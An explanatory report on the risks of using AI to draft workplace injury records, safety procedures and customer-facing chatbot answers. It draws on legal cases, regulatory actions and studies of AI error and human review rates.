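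A public authority may also use an injury report to evaluate a worker's claim for accident benefits. If it uses AI to do so, its system is high-risk under another part of Annex III. The employer's drafting tool does not fall under that part merely because the authority reads the report, since an employer that reports an accident to meet its own legal obligation is not acting on the authority's behalf.

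This interpretation is provisional. The guidelines are a draft for consultation, and even the final version will not bind the courts. The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into products under EU safety legislation, such as machinery, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it in the recitals to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. An employer that buys an incident tool in 2026 will probably still be using it when the duties begin, so it is worth asking the vendor now how it classifies the product and why.

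Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a narrower European rule that has applied since 2018, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An entry in an accident book may have no such effect by itself, but an automatic refusal of sick pay based on that entry very likely would. If a person makes the decision, Article 22 no longer applies because the decision is not solely automated, whereas a human decision does not change the classification under the AI Act. But the person has to consider the case and be free to reach a different answer. If a clerk clicks "approve" on every refusal without considering it, the decision is still solely automated.

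## Outputs that go to customers, workers and the public

An output needs a stricter check when it goes to people who did not produce it, mainly because they have less to compare it with. A customer, a site visitor or a packer on a first shift usually has only the text, cannot tell how it was made, and may act on it within minutes or hold the organisation to it. Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that companies generally owe a duty of care to workers, subcontractors, site visitors and sometimes the public. The duty typically requires as much care as is reasonably necessary in the circumstances, and the company owes it regardless of what software wrote the text.

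### A chatbot's answer and the page that contradicted it

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, Canada, ruled on a small claim by a customer who had relied on a chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week, but Air Canada's staff said the airline did not accept applications after travel.

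Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot, and in February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". They still could not agree on a refund, and the airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 for the difference in fares, with the rest covering interest and tribunal fees.

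Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling does not show whether it was a language model or whether a person had checked its wording. The date makes scripted answers more likely. The sum was small, and other courts do not have to follow the decision. The case is useful for how the tribunal dealt with the airline's best argument, that Moffatt could have found the mistake because the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

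### A review that missed errors, and documents without one

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote. It also cited a journal article that apparently does not exist and gave a real article by Terry Carney a false title. These details come from a journalist's enquiry in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025). Paoli (2025) also reports a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

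Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the government later released as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). Just before delivery, Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten an existing summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte called these publishing tasks. Completing a citation, unlike formatting one, requires supplying missing facts, and a model that lacks those facts can still produce something in the right format.

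Deloitte wrote that its team was trained to check AI output against source materials, and that the review of this output corrected some errors but missed others. A search for either of Crawford's books would have found nothing, so the reviewers evidently did not look up every reference. The academic Christopher Rudge identified the errors, and the *Australian Financial Review* raised them with Deloitte seven weeks after the date of the report.

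The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract, and later confirmed that Deloitte would repay it. Deloitte delivered corrected versions on 26 September and maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. That may well be true, but the department had warned that the errors could undermine the credibility of the whole analysis. A reader who finds one invented book cannot easily tell which other references are sound. Deloitte and the department also disagreed about disclosure. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that its client knew the cause of the errors, but the client replied that nobody had told it that generative AI was the cause.

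Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, used AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records, and it seems not to have reviewed them at all. Customers who bought its remedies for shingles and genital herpes depended on these documents but had no reason to see them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the company a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026. Manufacturing Chemist dates the inspection to October 2025 and describes the letter as probably the first to cite AI misuse as a breach of US manufacturing rules for drugs. In the letter, quoted in NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), the FDA wrote that a company that uses AI in this way "must review the AI generated documents"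 for accuracy and compliance.

FDA investigators found that Purolea had not done process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes the intended product. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA First AI cGMP Warning Letter*, the staff replied that the AI agent had never told them validation was required. A reviewer who only proofread the documents could also have missed the omission. Finding it takes someone who knows the requirements or works from a list of them.

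*Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* reports that Purolea has since stopped making drugs. AI was probably only part of the reason, since the inspectors also found other manufacturing violations and unlawful claims to treat disease. The letter does not prohibit AI drafting, and an attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not read it as a sign that the agency is against AI.

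### When an injured worker asks the chatbot

Workers are a separate audience because the employer owes them specific duties and they can less easily ignore what it tells them. Suppose a packer with a stapled hand types an account into the company's intake chatbot at night, and the chatbot replies that the case "does not need reporting". The packer will most naturally take this to mean "don't bother reporting it". The reply is true only in the sense that the employer does not have to report a stapled cut to OSHA within 24 hours if there was no hospital admission. The employer still has to record the injury, and the packer has a right to report it to the employer.

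The chatbot's reply also conflicts with section 1904.35 (eCFR), which says an employer's reporting procedure must not discourage a reasonable employee from reporting an injury accurately. The test is the procedure's likely effect, so neither the employer's good intentions nor this packer's persistence excuses the reply. The employer must also tell each employee that they have the right to report injuries and that it may not punish them for doing so, and the chatbot's reply undermines that notice.

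An accurate report often takes more than one message, though an employer could fairly object that the packer had already reported the injury by typing it in. The packer may stop before mentioning the lifting restriction. If the clinic had only closed the cut with butterfly bandages, the injury might not have been recordable on Tuesday, but it would have become recordable if the cut got infected and a doctor prescribed antibiotics on Friday. A worker who has already been told that the case does not count is less likely to come back to report later changes.

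The employer might also make the weaker argument that one bad answer is not a "procedure". If the company tells its workers to report injuries through the chatbot, the chatbot is the procedure, or a large part of it, and the next worker with staples may well get the same reply. The rule's wording dates from 2016 and does not mention software, so an employer could contest this reading, but the case would still be awkward to defend.

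The chatbot should therefore give no opinion on whether an injury counts. It can take the account, ask fixed questions about hospital admission, amputation and eye injuries, and alert a person at once if any answer is yes. Every conversation should end with the same approved text, which confirms that the company has received the report, repeats the worker's rights and names the person who will call.

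The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* recommends testing high-risk prompts with occupational health and safety professionals involved. Good prompts for this chatbot would be "it's only a small cut, do I have to tell anyone?", "my supervisor said to leave it" and "will this cost us the safety bonus?" Testers should try each prompt in every language the workers use, and repeat it several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days.

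### Safety procedures that a crew will follow

There is a good case for letting a model draft safety documents. In ASSP's *Making Safety Communication Understandable*, a safety professional in manufacturing describes writing for employees who did not finish high school or who speak English as a second language. The professional asked an AI tool for a plain-language radiation policy that followed South Carolina's regulations, then checked the draft against the legislation, and reports saving hours.

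That check works for a document whose correctness depends mostly on the law, but the correctness of a lockout procedure also depends on the machine. The procedure lists the steps for shutting off a machine and locking its energy sources so that nobody can start it during a repair. A draft might include the main switch but omit the compressed air left in a cylinder, and no regulation shows where that cylinder is. Someone who knows the machine has to check each step of the draft at the machine. National Law Review says AI can watch for missing locks, but it lists energy control procedures among the things that people must oversee.

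A survey by TRADESAFE, a company that sells lockout devices, suggests that this check is often missing. TRADESAFE published the results on its own website on 6 October 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026). Tilo (2026) reports in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* that the survey covered 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and skilled trades. Of the 399 who could see how their workplace produces safety documents, 51 percent said it uses generative AI to help write them.

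In TRADESAFE's survey, 74 percent of company leaders said that someone independently reviews the drafts, compared with 52 percent of supervisors and managers, 36 percent of frontline workers and 23 percent of safety professionals. The last figure is worrying because safety professionals are the people most likely to do the reviewing, so some leaders may be counting on a check that does not happen. But the groups may define "independent" differently. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) also says only that the other 77 percent of safety professionals "do not report" a review, and some of them may not have known whether there was one.

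The survey's figures on harm are weaker. Thirty-six percent of respondents said they had seen an AI-generated safety document with a fault such as an outdated requirement or a missing step. Twenty percent had seen a bad outcome linked to such an error, most often a near miss, and 3 percent had seen a serious injury. Yet only 31 percent of frontline workers said they could see how their workplace produces these documents, so many would have had to guess whether a model wrote a faulty one. Tilo also gives no comparable figure for procedures written by people, which sometimes omit steps too.

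TRADESAFE also ran a small experiment on blame, in which it showed respondents a flawed procedure and randomly told them that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it without review. When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 56 percent blamed the company's leadership or its safety department, compared with 49 percent for the human-written version and 39 percent for the reviewed draft. Only 9 percent blamed the employee who had handled the unreviewed document. These are opinions about an imaginary accident, and a court might assign blame quite differently, but they suggest that workers may not agree with an employer that blames the software.

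Herbert Post, a vice president of TRADESAFE, wants a named person to sign every lockout procedure. Signing takes almost no extra effort once someone has done the check, and it gives a mechanic who finds an unexpected valve somebody to call.

### Twenty messages a day, or two thousand

An organisation that answers messages from outside has four options. It can limit the software to choosing from approved answers, which a person has already checked. It can put each message through prior review. It can let a model answer live and hand some conversations to a person. Or it can do without a model. The table assumes a proper review takes five minutes.

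| Choice | 20 messages a day | 2,000 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Approved answers only | Reliable, but preparing the answers may take longer than replying by hand | Good for common questions, because one check covers many replies |
| Prior review of each message | 1 hour 40 minutes of work | 167 hours of work, or about 21 full-time reviewers |
| Live answers with handover | Little gained, since a person could take all 20 | Quick at any hour, but if 1 percent of answers are wrong, 20 people a day get a wrong one |
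| No model | One person replies and gets to know the cases | A form or phone line can still take reports, but questions need a large staff |

A single reviewer approving 2,000 messages in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. That is arguably worse than no review, because the company would believe the messages had been checked. With 20 messages, the reviewer would have enough time, but using the model may not save any. TechRadar's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* describes a survey of 8,316 adults who use AI at work, in which 39 percent said that checking the output took longer than writing their own version. Use.AI, which ran the survey, has a commercial interest in the subject, and the answers cover all kinds of work, but the result seems plausible for short replies to injured workers.

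Live answers are risky because people who get a wrong answer often have no reason to ask for a person. Moffatt had no cause to doubt the chatbot until the airline refused the refund. It is safer to route messages by subject, so that any message mentioning an injury, a symptom, a chemical or a machine fault goes straight to a person, however easy it looks to answer. Approved answers can go out of date or be matched to the wrong question. If Air Canada's chatbot was using a script, someone at the airline had probably approved the wrong text. Each approved answer therefore needs an owner and a review date.

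Most large employers should combine these options. A big workforce might send 2,000 messages a day, nearly all about shifts, badges and where to collect gloves, and only ten about an injury. Approved answers can cover the routine messages, and the ten about injuries are few enough for a person to answer without a model's draft.

### Why a disclaimer does not replace a check

A notice such as "AI-generated content may contain errors" appears under correct and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. Few readers will check the answer themselves. TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* reports on a survey of 2,000 UK workers in which only 24 percent said they verify an AI-generated answer before going ahead, and 39 percent had acted on one that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. O'Reilly, the learning company that commissioned the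 survey, benefits if employers worry about this. Even a conscientious packer has no practical way to check where a press stores its pressure.

A disclaimer also does not change the employer's duties. If the intake chatbot replies that a case does not need reporting, adding a disclaimer about legal advice does not make the reply less likely to discourage reporting. A lockout procedure with a missing step is just as dangerous with a warning at the top.

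Disclaimers can still be useful. A contract term may limit a company's liability, and *Moffatt* does not rule this out. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a suitable term would have protected the airline. A notice that a machine is answering, with a person's phone number, helps anyone who wants a second opinion.

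The most useful warnings are specific. "Nobody has checked step 4 in the Spanish version; ask Ana before you start" could prevent an injury, because the crew knows what to doubt and whom to ask. Someone has to go through the procedure before writing a warning like this.

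## How a wrong entry gets into the log unnoticed

Reviewers need to know what kinds of error to look for. Drafts of injury records tend to go wrong in seven ways, shown here with the packer's case.

| Error | In the sources | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Closed with staples" | Nothing about staples |
| Invention | Nothing about gloves | "Was wearing cut-resistant gloves" |
| Softened wording | "I can't close my fist" | "Some stiffness in the hand" |
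| Wrong category | Two days of restricted work | A tick under "other recordable cases" |
| Wrong person or date | Injury on Tuesday, supervisor's email on Wednesday | Wednesday's date as the date of injury |
| Filling a blank | Nobody noted the time | "9:00 a.m." |
| Adding blame | "The knife slipped" | "The packer failed to control the knife" |

Filling in a blank field is a kind of invention, but it has its own row because a form with set fields makes it more likely. Form 301 has a box to tick if the employer cannot determine the time of the event, but a tool that must return a value for every field may supply a time anyway.

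A material error is one that changes whether the employer records a case, how it classifies the case, or what a reader would do about it. The missing staples are material. The invented gloves affect no box on the log, but they are also material because a safety manager may conclude that the gloves do not work and order different ones. The invented time does little harm in a single case, but if the model writes 9:00 a.m. whenever nobody noted the time, the company will seem to have a problem with its morning shift.

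People usually show when they are unsure. A supervisor who doesn't know when an incident happened leaves the box empty or writes "about 9?", and a clerk who can't read the clinic's handwriting calls to ask. A language model's draft reads equally well whether or not the evidence supports it, so the reader loses this cue.

Omissions are the hardest errors to see. A reviewer can find an invention by looking in the sources for each statement in the draft, but to find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the sources and ask whether each fact is in the draft and, if it isn't, whether it matters. To check the single line about the packer, the reviewer has to read an account, an email and two pages from the clinic. Most of what the line leaves out does not belong there, so the reviewer also has to know which facts decide the case.

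### Two missing facts and a lower injury rate

Suppose the model reduces the packer's paperwork to "wound cleaned and dressed, returned to work". The clinic did clean the cut and put a dressing over the staples, and the packer did come back the next day. But the line omits the staples and mentions no restriction, and cleaning and covering a surface wound are both on OSHA's first-aid list. A clerk or rules engine working only from this line will apply the law correctly to incomplete facts and conclude that the case is not recordable.

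Either the staples or the lifting limit would have put the case on the log, so it could be left off only if the model omitted both. The two omissions can have the same cause, which makes them more likely to occur together. A model instructed to write a short, neutral line may cut clinical detail and advice about the next few days, which would remove both facts.

Once the clerk decides not to record the packer's case, there is no Form 301 and no line on the log for anyone to check. An executive who reviews the log in January sees only the other cases, which may all be recorded correctly. To find the packer's case, someone would have to compare the log with a separate list, such as the clinic's invoices.

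The case is also missing from the injury rate, the number of recordable cases per 100 full-time workers. The usual formula multiplies the number of cases by 200,000, which is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year of fifty 40-hour weeks, and divides the result by the hours that the staff actually worked. Suppose the warehouse's staff worked 800,000 hours, the equivalent of 400 full-time jobs, and its log has 12 cases:

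12 × 200,000 ÷ 800,000 = 3.0

With the packer's case included, the rate would be 3.25. If the model made the same mistake with one other stapled wound that year, the true count is 14 and the rate is 3.5, so the log's rate is too low by a seventh.

Nobody is likely to notice this from the total. At a site with about 14 injuries a year, the count can easily move by three or four by chance, so 12 looks like a slightly better year than usual. But the difference can affect whether OSHA inspects the site. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that OSHA uses employers' annual summaries to choose sites for comprehensive inspections, mostly sites with higher rates. If the cut-off were 3.2, leaving out the two cases would take this warehouse off the list.

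### What the SafeMTS figures measure

The closest large test on accident text comes from shipping. Shipping companies share near-miss reports in confidence through SafeMTS (Safe Maritime Transportation System), a US government programme. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Applying Large Language Models to Maritime Near-Miss Safety Data Analysis* (2025) describes how a project team used language models to fill in database fields, such as the causes of an event, from the written accounts. The database held 19,161 records from eight companies. Maritime experts labelled 200 randomly chosen records by picking values from drop-down menus, and the team compared the models' choices with theirs.

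The results include an "error rate" that the bureau does not define. It is 0 percent in every test for Maverick, the larger of the two Meta models the team lists. Yet in one of those tests, Maverick found none of the expert's causes in 21 to 31 percent of records, so the error rate cannot be the share of wrong labels. It may be the share of unusable replies, such as causes that are not on the menu. That would fit the 10 to 25 percent for the much smaller Llama 3.2, but this is a guess.

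"At least one match" is defined as the share of records in which the model gave at least one value that the expert also gave. The bureau calls it "a more forgiving measure". If the expert chose equipment failure and poor planning, and the model gave equipment failure and fatigue, the record counts as a match, although the model missed one cause and gave another that the expert did not. Listing more causes also raises a model's chance of a match. Across the full database, the totals give an average of about 1.6 causes per record, although the bureau's text gives 1.2.

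The team also made the question easier by merging 23 possible causes into 11. Carelessness, laziness, distraction and fatigue all became "mental lapse". Merging makes sense if the finer labels are unreliable, but a match on "mental lapse" does not show that the model can tell fatigue from carelessness. A company would deal with a tired crew differently from a careless one. With merged causes, worked examples and some extra text from the reports, Maverick reached 83 to 94 percent.

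Experts working by hand had filled in a cause for about 2 percent of the bureau's 19,161 records, and after the models had run, all but two had at least one. The bureau cautions that its earlier counts of filled fields do not reflect accuracy, and the same must be true of the later ones. In one test, Maverick matched the experts on at least one cause in 88 percent of records. If that rate held for the whole database, about 2,300 records would contain no cause that an expert would have chosen. Analysts could once see from an empty field that nobody had identified a cause, but a wrong cause looks the same as a correct one.

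This may still be a good trade for the bureau's purpose. Someone looking for patterns in 19,000 near misses can learn more from mostly right labels than from blanks, and the bureau describes its results as exploratory. But each line in an injury log is about a particular worker, so correct entries for other people do not make up for a wrong one.

One of the bureau's examples shows how blame can enter a record. Someone moving a chair on a ship's bridge "accidentally bumped" a switch, and three watertight doors closed and cut two extension cords. The extracted causes include poor design, because the bridge panel had no alarm, and poor planning, because the crew had run cables through the doors. The extracted cause for the bump is "Carelessness". The bureau presents this as an example of what the method can do, not as a mistake.

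The reporter had described an accident, and the crew responded by putting a cover over the switch. "Carelessness" suggests a different remedy, talking to whoever moved the chair. The model picked the word from a set list of causes, and a person using the same list might have picked it too. A company that finds blame in its AI-coded incidents should therefore check its list of causes before it replaces the model.

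### Missed cases and false alarms

Whether an incident is recordable is a yes-or-no question, and a study of road accidents gives a better idea of how models answer questions of this kind. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models*, tested whether models could identify secondary crashes from Kentucky police officers' written accounts. A secondary crash results from an earlier one, for example when a driver runs into the traffic queued behind it. Trained analysts had read 1,771 accounts from 2022 and found 437 secondary crashes.

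| Model | Missed, out of 437 | False alarms, out of 1,334 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 26 | 170 |
| RoBERTa, trained on Kentucky reports | 47 | 38 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 62 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) | 78 | 52 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 105 | 67 |
| Logistic regression | 145 | 156 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and more of them usually make it more capable. RoBERTa is a far smaller language model that sorts text but does not write it, and logistic regression is a statistical method that here works from word counts. RoBERTa made the fewest mistakes of the six overall, but it first had to be trained on nearly 15,000 labelled accounts, more than a warehouse with 14 injuries a year will ever have.

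Accuracy is a poor way to choose among these models. Llama 3 was right 93 percent of the time, but a program answering "no" to everything would have scored 75 percent. Gemma 3 had the lowest accuracy of the four large models, at 89 percent, but it missed 6 percent of the secondary crashes, while Llama 3 missed 14 percent. An employer screening for recordable cases should probably prefer Gemma's pattern of errors, because a false alarm takes someone a few minutes to check, while a missed case may never reach the log.

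The police had done much worse. An earlier analysis that Zhang and Chen cite found that only 8 to 13 percent of the crashes coded as secondary in 2015–2017 were actually secondary, and that many real secondary crashes had no such code. The form asked about a "secondary collision", which officers often took to mean a second impact within the same crash. Kentucky had added a help prompt in 2013, but the confusion continued. Supervisors can misread "first aid" in the same way. The large models received a strict definition and rules for awkward cases each time, which probably explains part of their advantage.

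The comparison also makes the models look better than they would on unfiltered accounts. The researchers had filtered the accounts before the test, so about a quarter of the remaining ones described secondary crashes. Kentucky has around 150,000 crashes a year. If a model wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of them, it would produce 750 false alarms, more than the 437 real secondary crashes in the 2022 test.

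A tool that works well on one organisation's reports may also fail on another's. In *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained software to pick out severe incidents in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. They used two tools, neither of them a chatbot. One was BlueBERT, a small language model trained on medical text, and the other was a simpler method called a support vector machine. They scored both by how often the software ranks a randomly chosen severe report above a randomly chosen milder one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1.

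On reports from the hospital department that supplied the training data, BlueBERT scored 0.81 and the simpler method 0.82. On an international collection of reports from other centres, BlueBERT fell to 0.56, about as good as guessing, and the simpler method to 0.42, which is worse. Further training on some of the international reports raised BlueBERT's score to 0.78. Even then, when the researchers set it to flag 20 percent of reports, it caught only 18 of 39 severe ones. At 50 percent, it caught 31, but false alarms rose from 5 to 27.

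Staff at the same department scored 0.81 on 59 reports that researchers had edited for clarity, while the simpler method scored 0.85 and the retrained BlueBERT scored 0.74. The staff also disagreed a good deal with one another about severity. Some of a model's apparent mistakes are therefore cases on which two experienced people would disagree, and a company that checks its tool against a single reviewer will count them as errors.

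Workplace accident reports show a milder version of the same problem. Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, trained classifiers on French construction accidents to tell whether a passage described the work situation, an unfavourable condition, the accident itself or its consequences. Without further training, the best methods averaged about 85.7 percent, with the four categories weighted equally. They did worse, and less consistently, on one private company's reports. A vendor's accuracy figure from other customers' data is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool will work in a warehouse whose supervisors write in their own shorthand.

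### Damage from repeated editing

In each of these tests, a model reads a text once, but an injury record may pass through a model several times. The packer's account becomes a summary, the summary becomes a description on Form 301, and somebody later asks for a shorter version or a different layout. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how documents change over a long series of edits in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*.

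The three Microsoft researchers gave models pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. The researchers chained ten such pairs, making 20 edits, and scored the result with a program written for each kind of document. The program ignored harmless changes, such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g, but penalised a wrong quantity heavily.

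The study tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. After two edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 96.8 percent, GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 and Claude 4.6 Opus 94.2. After 20, they scored 80.9, 71.5 and 73.1, an average loss of about a quarter. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half. Most models handled Python code almost without loss but did much worse on ordinary prose and specialised records. The damage came from a few severe errors, which are harder to spot than general decay. Four models were also tested with tools for reading and writing files and running code, and did slightly worse with them than without.

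Laban and colleagues warn against reading too much into the absolute scores. Their documents ran to several thousand words or word fragments, the models were also given a larger amount of irrelevant material, and few people would put a Form 301 through 20 rewrites. Newer models may also do better. The experiment is more relevant to the log as a whole than to a single form. If a clerk pastes the year's log into a chatbot and asks it to sort the cases by department, then to put them back in date order with shorter descriptions, the model has to write out every line again, including those that nobody wanted changed. A "2" in the day count could become a "20", even in an entry that a person approved months ago.

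### Errors in AI-written care notes

The employer's sources may already contain a language model's errors when the employer's own tool reads them. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. If the packer's clinic uses one and it makes an error in the note, a reviewer can confirm that Form 301 matches the note and still approve a false statement.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient. In the largest group, UK clinicians talked to actors playing patients, and the researchers wrote 40 of the consultations themselves. They used AI models to propose errors in the 565 resulting notes, then told two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, to reject every proposed error they could reasonably defend. A third model settled disagreements. In 31.3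 percent of the notes, at least one proposed error was not rejected. Two doctors, one of them an author, checked small samples and upheld 32 of 33 findings.

Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, two scribes recorded a treatment that the clinician had explicitly taken back. The same mistake could put a case on the log that does not belong there. If a nurse says she will use staples but then uses Steri-Strips instead, a note that still lists staples records medical treatment when the worker received only first aid.

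The figure of one note in three depends on what counts as an error. Given the same evidence but a more lenient instruction for accepting proposed errors, the same model accepted 79.0 percent of them instead of 9.3 percent. The scribes also had no access to patient records, and such records might have prevented the invented identities and dates. When those errors are excluded, the share of faulty notes drops to 24.8 percent. A buyer who hears that a product has a 5 percent error rate should therefore ask who counted the errors and how they defined one.

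The share of errors that are omissions is also unclear. Several earlier audits found between 54 and 86 percent, while Fox and colleagues found 23.1 percent. Different counting methods may explain much of the gap, since Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4 percent of notes, close to the 18 percent in a pilot that also counted by note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an omission rate of 3.45 percent and an invention rate of 1.47 percent from another evaluation. According to Fox and colleagues, the first is a share of the sentences in the transcript and the second a share of the sentences in the note, so the two rates can't be compared directly. Omissions are clearly common, but the evidence does not support a fixed ratio of omissions to other errors.

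Similar reports come from public services, but they are based on less measurement. Ontario's auditor general found that most of the AI scribes approved for the province's doctors produced inaccurate, incomplete or fabricated notes, according to the OECD's summary, *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, so the audit itself is a better source for details.

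The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, studied transcription tools in British social work. The charity CARE's account of the study, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records. Such a warning can affect decisions about a person's care long after the conversation. The researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities (Browne Jacobson, *AI transcription in social work records*, 2026), so the study shows that these errors happen but not how often. Social workers also reported saving time. In *Scribe and prejudice*, the institute's Parker (2026) argues that the tools could give them considerably more time with people, but that poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences.

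### Compared with the logs that people keep

Injury records were incomplete long before language models. GAO estimated that employers submitted the required annual summaries for only 35 percent of covered establishments for 2016, 42 percent for 2017 and 46 percent for 2018. In 2019, OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have submitted their data, and it sent reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them.

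These figures do not show how many injuries are missing from logs, because submitting a summary on time is separate from recording every injury. But there are reasons to expect some under-recording. The people who decide what to record often benefit from a low injury rate, which can protect a bonus, help to win a contract and make an inspection less likely. The risk of a penalty may also fade over time, since GAO notes that a federal court decision in April 2012 effectively limited the period in which OSHA can cite record-keeping violations.

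It is therefore unfair to compare a model with a perfect clerk. Studies have compared AI and human medical notes directly, but their results are hard to interpret. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor, Palm and colleagues (2025), that found invented content in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes on the same encounters. The physicians' figure may be so high because the standard was too strict or because doctors add things they know from elsewhere. Fox and colleagues also cite Reddy and colleagues (2026), who had 30 raters compare notes from eleven AI products with notes by 18 people, without knowing which were which. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality, though the test covered only five standard cases.

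A model probably removes some errors from injury records and adds others. It can apply a definition that officers or supervisors keep misreading, as in Kentucky, and it doesn't earn a bonus for a low injury count. It can also point out a lifting restriction on the second page of a clinic's note that a hurried clerk would not have read. But it cannot record an injury that nobody reported, and it may fill in a plausible answer where a person would have left a gap. Without comparing records of the same injuries made with and without a model, nobody can say whether it increases or reduces the total number of errors. The answer will be different for a company with a careful clerk than for one whose log is mostly empty.

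The change in the kind of error is easier to predict. A clerk's mistakes vary from day to day, while a model tends to repeat its own at every site. The repetition increases the damage but also makes other cases of the same error easier to find. Once somebody notices that the packer's staples were left out, the company can search its clinic paperwork for the word "staples" and compare each case with the log. It can't search this way for injuries that a tired clerk forgot.

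## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Prior review protects the log only if reviewers find the errors. Their catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors they missed. Researchers therefore plant errors in drafts or advice and count how many the reviewers miss.

### Doctors checking drafted replies

The experiment closest to checking an incident report is by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, some of them false statements and others omissions that could harm the patient. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits had removed the errors before the replies were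 "sent".

*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of 20 physicians failed to fix the errors in AI-drafted messages properly, a catch rate of about 25 to 35 percent. The physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. If a model made a material error in 20 of a company's 200 injury descriptions, a reviewer with a catch rate of 30 percent would correct six and approve the other 14.

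The study was small and had no comparison group that wrote replies from scratch or reviewed a colleague's drafts, so it cannot show how many of these errors the physicians missed because a machine had written the draft. The measure was also strict, since a physician who noticed an error but thought it harmless would count as having missed it.

Clinicians seem to change AI-drafted replies more when the patients are real. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. Many of these edits may only have shortened the drafts rather than corrected errors, since the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies.

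Rewording also takes time that the reviewer could spend on checking. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-generated replies with what physicians would write, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). According to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (2026), the drafts often created more editing work than they saved.

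### Doctors given wrong advice

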